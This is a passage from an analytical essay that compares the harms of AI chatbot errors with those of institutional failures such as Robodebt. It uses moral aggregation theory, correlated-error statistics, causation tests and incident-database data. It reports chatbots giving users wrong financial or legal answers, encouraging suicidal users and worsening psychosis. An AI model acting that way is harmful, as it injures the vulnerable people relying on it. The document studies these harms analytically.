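The argument starts from the claim that it would be worse for a large enough number of people to suffer some terrible mutilation than for one person to die. It would be worse still for an even larger number to suffer something slightly less terrible. The comparisons continue through broken and sprained ankles down to mild headaches. If each step is worse than the one before, and "worse than" carries over from step to step, then enough headaches are worse than a death. To avoid this conclusion, one has to find a step where no number of the smaller harms could outweigh a single larger one. Norcross thinks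 there is no plausible step of this kind. For example, if no number of mutilations could outweigh a death, it would be better for everyone else in the universe to be severely mutilated than for one person to die.

He also thinks most people already accept trades like this. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would almost certainly save many American lives every year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. Killing people is no better when nobody knows which deaths the higher limit caused. Some of the victims also never accepted the risk in return for faster journeys, including children and people who die from the extra pollution without going near a car.

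Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter version. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since the expected number of deaths is then about five. And it is better for five million people to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for a day. Norcross concludes that one death is better than five million such headaches.

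The same reasoning applies to money. Driving a hundred miles on American roads carries very roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and many people would make that drive to save $100. If they are right to, then five million losses of $100, which wrong answers about savings accounts might cause, are worse than one death.

On Norcross's view, the regulator should protect the chatbot users if there are enough of them, even if it could prevent Robodebt's deaths instead. But proving that some number is large enough doesn't show that 200 million is. The number of A$4 losses needed to outweigh a suicide and several hundred thousand frightening letters could exceed the world's population.

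His argument can also be used to defend AI assistants. If the convenience of faster roads can justify some deaths, the convenience of quick answers for a billion people might justify some too. A company making this case would have to show that it couldn't provide the same convenience more safely. That is harder to show for a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager than for a motorway.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument depends on a false assumption and that the comparison with speed limits is doubtful. The chain does seem to have a gap. Even if enough cases of any harm short of the worst would outweigh some greater harm, the steps might keep shrinking and never reach death, just as the numbers ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on keep increasing but never reach 1. Norcross's short argument avoids this problem because it has only two steps. Someone who rejects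 its conclusion would have to say that a tiny risk of death is worse than a day's headache, and then explain why they would take that risk by driving to the chemist for aspirin.

### Counting only the losses that come close

Many people agree with Scanlon about Jones and with Parfit about Blue. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to explain how they could hold both views consistently. He starts from two common judgements. The first is that it is better to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden than to save one person from death. The second is that it is better to save one person from death than to spare any number of people a very minor harm.

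Under his principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, everyone who would benefit from help has a claim to it. As Tomlin describes it in *On Limited Aggregation*, a claim is stronger if help would do the person more good and if they are worse off to begin with. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. One then adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and ignores the rest.

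The A$4 losses are almost certainly irrelevant. With η at 1, a Robodebt recipient in the worked example loses about 1,300 times as much welfare as a chatbot user, so the regulator should prevent Robodebt however many users there are. A user who loses US$100, or about A$150, is a harder case, because the recipient's loss is then about 33 times as large and "strong enough" has no numerical threshold. A user who loses a few thousand dollars by following bad investment advice has a relevant claim on any reasonable reading, and if there are enough such users, the regulator should protect them instead.

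The comparison depends on how consumer losses are distributed as well as on their total. A loss of $500 million may not count at all if it is spread across five million people who each lose $100, but it may well outweigh the harm from Robodebt if it falls on 100,000 people who each lose $5,000.

Voorhoeve's principle can also give odd results when more people are added to each side. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim opposing it. A benefit system harms ten people by 10 units each, and a chatbot harms a hundred people by 3 units each. All the claims are relevant, and the harm totals 100 units for the benefit system and 300 for the chatbot, so the regulator should stop the chatbot's errors.

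If the benefit system also harms one more person by 20 units, and the chatbot harms two more people by 24 units each, the chatbot's total harm rises by more. But the hundred people it harms by 3 units each no longer count, because 3 is less than a quarter of 20. The counted totals are now 120 for the benefit system and 48 for the chatbot, so the regulator should switch to the benefit system.

This is one half of what the philosopher Joe Horton calls a fatal dilemma for limited aggregation, the family of views to which Voorhoeve's belongs. Versions that avoid this result imply instead that combining two groups that would each lose on their own can produce a group that wins. In *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart thinks the first problem would be devastating, but that a limited aggregationist can avoid it by choosing the right version. He thinks the second is unavoidable but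 tolerable.

The dilemma matters for any comparison that counts deaths and debts together. If the strongest claim competing with those of Robodebt's victims belongs to someone whom a chatbot's advice might kill, most of the A$2,000 debts could become irrelevant, just as the claims of the chatbot's hundred victims with smaller losses did. On this principle, people who cite a death to show how serious one side's errors are may be removing most of the other side's victims from the count.

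### One model, a billion users

Chatbots can make systematic mistakes, as governments do, although the usual argument treats chatbot mistakes as scattered. Millions of people may ask one model the same question, and if it has learned the wrong rule, it can give all of them the same wrong answer, which statisticians would call correlated error. Human advisers do make scattered mistakes. If a thousand bank clerks each misunderstand a different rule, their customers lose money in different ways.

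Correlation doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it makes the number much less predictable. If *N* people ask a question, each has a probability *p* of getting a wrong answer, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (rho), the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers is

√[N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)].

If a million people each get one answer, and each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is 10,000 regardless of how correlated the errors are. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 100, so the actual number will almost certainly be close to 10,000. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 10,000. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1 percent chance that everyone does.

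Common risk measures can miss this. Officials sometimes summarise an uncertain cost by giving the level it has a 90 percent chance of not exceeding. In the perfectly correlated case, that level is zero. HM Treasury's guide warns that such figures often fail to capture rare, extreme losses.

Real chatbots are somewhere in between. Their answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance, as the trial by Bean and colleagues showed. But chatbots from different companies can also make the same errors. All six tools in the first Which? test made the same mistake about compensation for delayed flights, so a passenger who doubted one chatbot and asked another would have got the same wrong answer.

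Such an error, like Robodebt's averaging rule, applies one false statement to everyone in the same situation and moves money in one direction, in this case from passengers to airlines. The losses can also fall mainly on poor people. Suppose 100,000 people who qualify for a benefit worth £1,000 a year ask a chatbot about it, and a wrong rule leads a tenth of them not to apply. Together, those 10,000 people would lose £10 million a year. In the worked example, the chatbot's users had incomes of A$60,000 a year, but these users would have incomes closer to those of Robodebt's victims, so the income weights would no longer favour one side.

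Their losses would also be large enough to count under Voorhoeve's principle, and they would have strong complaints under Scanlon's theory. The remaining difference is mostly one of power, since an applicant who ignores the chatbot will still get the money.

Correlation also makes the two kinds of error harder to separate. An official may refuse a claim because of a false rule from an AI model, and the applicant may ask a chatbot whether the refusal letter is right. If the chatbot runs on the same model, it may well confirm the mistake, and the applicant may decide not to appeal.

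## Harms that cannot be measured or traced to a cause

The comparisons so far depend on losses that somebody reported, refunded or went to court over. Premise 5 is that these losses are a fair guide to unrecorded ones. The record doesn't have to be complete. If it included a tenth of the harm from AI assistants and a tenth of the harm from institutional errors, the side that looked worse would still be worse. But the premise fails if the record includes a much larger share of one than of the other.

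### Unmeasured, without a unit, or without a known cause

People call a harm "unmeasurable" when nobody has measured it, when it has no agreed unit, or when nobody can show what caused it. More surveys would fix only the first of these problems.

Nobody has measured the harm AI assistants do by distorting the news. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries check about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news, and 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. The journalists did not study what readers came to believe, so this figure is an error rate rather than a measure of harm.

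One unmeasured harm of institutional errors is that eligible people stop claiming benefits. Someone who received a false Robodebt notice might lose a job years later and decide not to claim. Benefit records cover only people who claim, so they would not show that decision. A researcher could use tax records to check whether people who had received notices were less likely to claim after losing their income than similar people who had not, but nobody seems to have done so.

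Lost skills are easier to measure. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, Turkish high-school students who practised maths with a plain version of GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without it, but scored 17 percent lower than those students in a later exam without AI. There is no accepted way to convert that loss into a common unit of harm, such as dollars or the years of life satisfaction that the British Treasury uses.

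Lost trust in government is also hard to compare with financial harm. In a 2023 OECD survey of 30 countries, 44 percent of people had little or no trust in their national government. If a scandal raised that figure by two points, nobody could say how many false debts of A$2,000 would be equally bad. It isn't clear that all lost trust is a harm, since some Australians paid money they didn't owe because they trusted their Robodebt letters.

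Other harms are visible but have no established cause. A doctor can see that a patient became psychotic after weeks of talking to a chatbot, but cannot tell whether the patient would have become ill anyway. Similarly, Statistics Netherlands found that the share of Dutch people who trusted the lower house of parliament fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022. The childcare benefits scandal brought down the cabinet during those years, but the country also had pandemic restrictions, very long coalition talks and soaring energy prices.

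### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual test of whether something caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well in Jake Moffatt's case, because he would have paid the lower fare but for the chatbot's answer.

The but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, works badly when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose a benefits officer's manual contains an out-of-date rule, a chatbot gives the officer the same rule, and the officer refuses a claim, losing the claimant £1,000. Either source alone would have led the officer to refuse the claim, so under the test neither caused the loss, although the claimant would have been paid if both had been right.

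Courts have faced this problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, and they have generally held whoever set each fire responsible. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that gives the same result. Under his test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The chatbot's answer meets this test because it was sufficient together with the officer's reliance on it and the officer's power to refuse the claim, and those two conditions would not have been sufficient without it.

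The right test depends on the decision. If a department wants to know what it would gain by fixing only the chatbot, it should use the but-for test, which shows that it would gain nothing. A court deciding who should compensate the claimant needs a test like Wright's.

When several causes could each have produced the same harm, adding up the harm that the but-for test assigns to each one gives less than the total. This makes AI's part in institutional errors look smaller, because public bodies have several layers of rules and people that can produce the same result. DOGE, for instance, would probably have cancelled most of the humanities grants even without ChatGPT. When a person follows a chatbot's advice alone at home, fewer other causes could have led to the same harm, although a web search might also have misled them.

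### Excess risk

When nobody can tell which individuals a product harmed, researchers can compare groups:

excess cases = people exposed × (risk among exposed people − risk among similar unexposed people).

If 120 in a million chatbot users develop an illness in a year, and 100 in a million otherwise identical non-users do, the chatbot accounts for about 20 extra cases. Nobody can say which 20. For any one of the 120, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is roughly 20 ÷ 120, or 17 percent. (This simple version assumes that the chatbot adds cases and doesn't just bring some forward.)

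Civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, which on this formula means the risk must more than double. A chatbot that raised a risk by a fifth could harm many people, but each would lose in court if the increased risk were the only evidence. This makes harm from AI assistants look smaller. People sent a false debt don't have this problem, because the letter names the person and the amount.

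Some compensation schemes accept weaker proof of cause. Hilbert describes a US scheme for people exposed to radiation, which pays if the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the illness. The US vaccine injury fund makes about 60 percent of its awards through settlements in which the government has not concluded that a vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert suggests the vaccine fund as a model for AI. Such a scheme would help injured people, but the number of payments would be a poor measure of how many injuries AI had caused.

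### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

The best-known numbers on chatbots and mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations showed signs of a crisis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, applies those shares to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The table shows these estimates alongside population rates.

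| | ChatGPT users in a given week | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15 percent, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible planning or intent | 1.8 percent of US adults made a suicide plan in the past year |
| Psychosis | 0.07 percent, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.39 percent have a psychotic disorder at a given time |

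The suicide rate in the last column comes from the 2025 national survey by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026). The psychosis rate is the median across studies published between 1990 and 2015, taken from *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues* (Moreno-Küstner, Martín and Pastor, 2018).

This table doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents either problem, and the low figure for psychosis is not evidence that the product is safe. At the population rate, about 3.1 million of the 800 million users would have a psychotic disorder whether or not they used ChatGPT, more than five times as many as OpenAI detected. But a person with schizophrenia may ask only about unrelated things, such as recipes, in a given week, and people who are severely ill may use ChatGPT less than others do.

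The suicide figures cover different periods, so they need converting before anyone can compare them. If every American who made a plan did so within a single week, the share planning in any given week would be

1.8 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.035 percent.

OpenAI's 0.15 percent is more than four times the roughly 0.035 percent expected if each person's planning lasts one week. Across 800 million users, the difference is about 920,000 more people in crisis each week than expected. If planning lasted ten weeks, the expected weekly share would be about 0.35 percent, and there would be about 1.6 million fewer people in crisis than expected. The excess becomes a shortfall when planning lasts a little over four weeks, and the survey does not measure how long it lasts.

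The rate of suicidal thoughts in the general population is also uncertain. Most ChatGPT users are not American, and American rates seem to be high. SAMHSA found that 5.3 percent of US adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries* cites international surveys from 2001 to 2007 in which the figure was about 2 percent in both rich and poorer countries.

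OpenAI's numbers could also be wrong. The company warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when real cases are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of those flagged. Suppose 1,000 in a million users are planning suicide. A detector that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags only 0.06 percent of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people. That matches OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent, but about 40 percent of the people flagged would not be planning suicide.

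Even a perfect count of users in distress would not measure the harm done by ChatGPT. Some people open the app because they are already in crisis, and some may feel better afterwards.

Measuring the excess risk would require a comparison group of similar people who don't use the chatbot or who use a safer version of it. Volunteers who avoid chatbots wouldn't be a fair comparison, because they probably differ from users in age, loneliness and other ways. When OpenAI releases an improved safeguard, it could create a fair comparison by giving the safeguard to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else. It would then have to compare outcomes such as suicide attempts and deaths, not just what users typed.

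Such a study would have to be very large. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. A study with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent difference in that rate would need to follow about 12 million people per group for a year. Suicide attempts are more common, at 0.9 percent of US adults a year, so a study of attempts would need about 180,000 people per group. ChatGPT has enough users for either study, but researchers would need permission to link accounts to medical or death records.

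*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at a Tennessee medical centre from December 2022 to April 2026. It found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. Seventeen of them were having a first episode, but the chatbot seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

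Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 percent "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01 percent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. The match means very little, because the first figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of messages. The 28 cases are those in which a patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician recorded it, so the real number at that hospital is probably higher. The researchers acknowledge that the study cannot show that chatbots were the cause.

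*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from users, relatives and friends. About a third mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 6 percent mentioned an earlier psychosis. These accounts help describe what happens to people, but the researchers asked only for reports of harm, so even a larger collection could not show how common the harm is among users.

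### Many hands

Even when an institution has clearly harmed someone, it can be unclear who in the institution did it. In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them.

AI adds more parties to a government decision. Suppose a vendor sells a chatbot that invents a study, a consultant cites the study in a report, an official turns the report into a policy, and a minister approves it. People lose their benefits under the policy, but each party has a partly true excuse. The vendor warned customers to check the chatbot's answers, the consultant assumed the department would review the report, the official trusted a well-known firm, and the minister read a two-page summary.

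Thompson thought one should ask what each person contributed, what they knew and what they could have done differently, rather than blame whoever is at the top or everyone collectively. Hilbert takes a similar approach to AI and would give each party a share of the liability based on how specific its intentions were and whether it could have foreseen that kind of harm. Where nobody can separate the shares, he points to the US law on cleaning up toxic waste, under which a company that contributed is liable unless it can show otherwise.

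Harm from AI assistants can also be hard to trace, because one company may train the model, another may build the product, and the user writes the prompt. But usually fewer steps separate the model from the injury than in an AI-informed government decision. The user may also have the transcript, whereas a person refused a benefit has never seen the consultant's draft.

When many people contribute to a decision, it is harder to assign blame for the harm it causes, but the harm can still be visible. The Australian government paid compensation for Robodebt without any court deciding which officials were at fault. AI's share of the harm is lost, however, so the harm from AI errors in governments and consultancies looks smaller than it is, while the total for institutional errors is roughly unchanged.

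### What leaves a paper trail

Institutions leave much better evidence than private conversations do. When a public body takes money from people, it records their names and the amounts. Courts and inquiries can order it to hand over documents, and a compensation scheme then produces a total.

That evidence takes years to emerge. The royal commission reported eight years after Robodebt began, and Michigan's damages settlement took more than ten. If a government made a comparable mistake with a language model in 2025, the equivalent documents might not appear until the 2030s. So although institutional errors look large in the record overall, those involving recent AI look small.

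Losses from AI assistants often leave no public trace. The conversation is private, and the user may tell nobody else, like the woman in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The user may also never notice the loss. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain imagines Suzy, a 63-year-old retiree who asks a chatbot when to start claiming her state pension. The chatbot overlooks her husband's poor health and the higher medical premiums she will pay in two years. She can't tell good advice from bad, so she never calls a planner and may never learn how much money she lost.

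Jain thinks the Pearl survey on AI financial advice probably undercounts losses because it includes only those that people noticed. He may be right about unnoticed losses, but people may also have blamed a chatbot for losses it didn't cause. The wealth gaps in the lifetime simulation would be even harder for a user to notice than Suzy's mistake.

People who notice a small loss usually have no good reason to sue. If someone has lost $100 and has a 70 percent chance of winning it back, a claim is worth $70 on average, which doesn't cover a day off work, let alone a lawyer. Economists and lawyers call this decision not to act rational apathy. Millions of people could each sensibly give up $100 this way, and there would be no court record of their losses.

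Class actions spread the cost of suing by letting one group of lawyers bring a claim for everyone who suffered the same wrong. The Robodebt class actions worked partly because the government had applied one rule to everyone and had records of what it took. Chatbot users ask different questions, get different answers and act on them differently, so a court might have to examine each person's reliance separately. Terms of service can also limit class actions. OpenAI's terms for US users, for example, have required individual arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions, although users could opt out of arbitration within a set period.

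A chatbot that gave everyone the same false rule would be easier to challenge in court, since the people who received it could be identified from the company's logs. Until someone wins such a case, rational apathy (not suing because the loss is too small to justify the effort) makes losses from AI assistants look smaller.

### What incident databases miss

Several organisations try to record AI's failures directly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two best-known databases work. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles they happen to have read, and human editors decide which submissions count as incidents. It listed 1,460 incidents in 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them.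 It listed 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to incidents.

The OECD's system groups articles from a four-day period, so a lawsuit or a follow-up story a month later can appear as a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues still think the totals are a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported.

A harm has to get through six stages to be counted in a database. Somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record of it and tell someone who reports it. The report then has to reach the database and meet its criteria for inclusion. If 90 percent of cases of one kind of harm get through each stage, 53 percent end up in the database. If 50 percent of cases of another kind get through each stage, under 2 percent do. Two equally common harms would then appear in the database in a ratio of 34 to 1.

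Mengesha and colleagues think that the harms most likely to be noticed are sudden, dramatic, consumer-facing ones that affect articulate English speakers, such as a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral. They think people would probably miss the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. However, the databases overrepresent large AI companies from English-speaking countries, according to the study.

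This bias makes unpublicised institutional errors and ordinary consumer losses look smaller than the chatbot scandals that journalists like to write about. Newspapers don't usually report that someone missed a £200 tax refund.

Slow harms are especially likely to go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report. None of its incidents includes a child's own account. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes similar harms among chatbot users generally, such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can occur even if no single answer is unsafe.

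Databases also repeat the press's mistakes. The AI Incident Database's entry on the West Midlands Police case includes The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). According to the headline, the error was used to justify a ban, but the advisory group had first agreed on the ban eight days before it received the report.

Changes over time in the number of reported AI failures are also hard to interpret. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, publicity about AI leads to more reports, while failures attract less coverage as they become routine. The paper suggests that the growing underreporting is probably the much larger effect.

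Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations between US users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm included a response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Using OpenAI's percentages and figures on web traffic, they arrived at about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By contrast, after they removed duplicates and general commentary, the OECD database had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

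The millions are bad responses, while the handful are mostly deaths and injuries, so the two figures measure different things. The estimates of bad responses are probably also too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took the share from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that it chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them.

The estimated trend is more reliable than either year's total, because an error that affects both years equally cancels out. The number of relevant conversations roughly tripled while the number of bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7, so chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation.

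Incident-reporting laws won't fill these gaps soon. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law and New York's forthcoming one cover only a few leading developers, and only events far more extreme than a wrong benefit decision.

### No right to know that AI was involved

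People harmed by an official decision can report AI's part in it only if they know AI was involved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on 49 AI policy documents from 19 US states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. The researchers looked for anything that would let a person learn that AI had influenced a decision, challenge the decision and have it corrected.

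Thirty-one of the documents are about AI governance in North Carolina. The researchers found no AI-specific right to any of these in effect as of 8 September 2026 for the AI systems that the state runs. State agencies have to keep inventories of their AI systems and are supposed to notify people the systems may affect. But the document that requires notice, by its own terms, creates no enforceable right. The state's plan recommends telling people about AI in decisions on benefits by March 2027 and appointing staff to handle complaints about AI by December 2027. Agencies could miss these dates without breaking any law because the plan only recommends them.

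The finding is about one state, North Carolina, where someone refused public assistance can still ask for a county hearing, then a state hearing, and then go to court. They could win the benefit without anyone mentioning the chatbot that gave the case worker the wrong rule, and the records would then show an ordinary mistake.

A 2024 memorandum required US federal agencies to notify people about some uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept human oversight and appeals. Without notice, AI errors in government look smaller than they are, by an unknown amount.

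### Three ways to count

The record understates both kinds of harm. Losses from AI assistants can go unrecorded because use is private and people often decide a loss isn't worth pursuing. AI's part in official mistakes is hard to see because of delay, the number of people involved and the lack of notice that AI was used. Premise 5 therefore has little support, but this doesn't show which harm the record understates more. The ranking depends on how one accounts for the unrecorded harm.

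| Method | Assistants compared with all institutional errors | Assistants compared with AI errors in governments and consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Count only proven harm | Institutions are far worse | Too little is proven to rank them |
| Set upper and lower bounds | The ranges overlap | The ranges overlap |
| Give weight to worst cases | Assistants may be worse for deaths, institutions for false debts | Depends on which disasters seem plausible |

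Counting only harm that a court, an inquiry or a government has accepted favours the usual argument that government decisions do more harm than AI assistants. Robodebt alone took A$751 million, and the royal commission found that at least three suicides resulted from it. For AI assistants, the clearest proven loss is the C$812.02 awarded to Moffatt. Lawsuits over deaths have so far produced allegations and settlements, but no finding that a chatbot was the cause. Robodebt's total is roughly 800,000 times Moffatt's, but that gap reflects differences in record-keeping more than differences in harm.

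The institutional side's lead in proven losses also depends on a system that probably wasn't AI. If fixed-rule software is excluded, those losses shrink to items like Deloitte's refund of A$97,587.11, and it would be meaningless to rank the two sides by one refund and one airline ticket.

Upper and lower bounds show how uncertain the totals are. The Harris survey suggests that between 4 and 7 million American adults would say a chatbot's advice had hurt their finances. If their average loss was between $10 and $1,000, the total is between $40 million and $7 billion. Suppose that American public bodies make 100 million decisions about people's money each year, that AI errors wrongly change between one in 100,000 and one in 100 of them, and that each mistake costs someone $2,000. The total is then between $2 million and $2 billion a year.

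All of these inputs are guesses except the survey's numbers of people, but the width of the ranges is realistic. The ranges overlap from $40 million to $2 billion, so either source of harm could be worse. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, as both of these do. Adding fixed-rule systems would raise the lower end for institutions, since Robodebt took an average of about A$170 million a year, but the two ranges would still overlap.

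Better data could narrow the ranges fairly cheaply. Researchers could ask people in the next survey how much they lost. Auditors could take a random sample of benefit refusals and check whether the case worker had used a chatbot and whether its answer was right.

Someone who gives extra weight to worst cases would look at possible deaths. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so among 800 million ChatGPT users one would expect around 72,000 suicides a year even if the product had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, but nobody would notice without a comparison group.

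The United States has about 13 times Australia's population, so a scheme like Robodebt there would give about 5.6 million people debts calculated by averaging their income. Scaling up the three known suicides gives about 39 over the life of the scheme, or 9 a year, although the commission was confident that there had been more than three. On these numbers, the worst case for AI assistants involves more deaths but fewer false debts than the worst case for governments.

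This method's result depends too much on which side imagines the larger disaster. A learned model that wrongly stopped the pensions of 50 million people would be worse than a repeat of Robodebt, and a chatbot that gave a billion people the same dangerous advice about a common medicine might be worse still.

The method also leaves out the chance that chatbots save lives. One compromise, the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. These are 720 deaths prevented and 720 caused a year for ChatGPT, and no deaths and 9 deaths for the American Robodebt. With equal weights, ChatGPT averages zero deaths a year and Robodebt averages 4.5, so Robodebt ranks as worse. Raising the weight on the worst case to 51 percent reverses the ranking, because ChatGPT's average rises to about 14 deaths while Robodebt's stays below 5.
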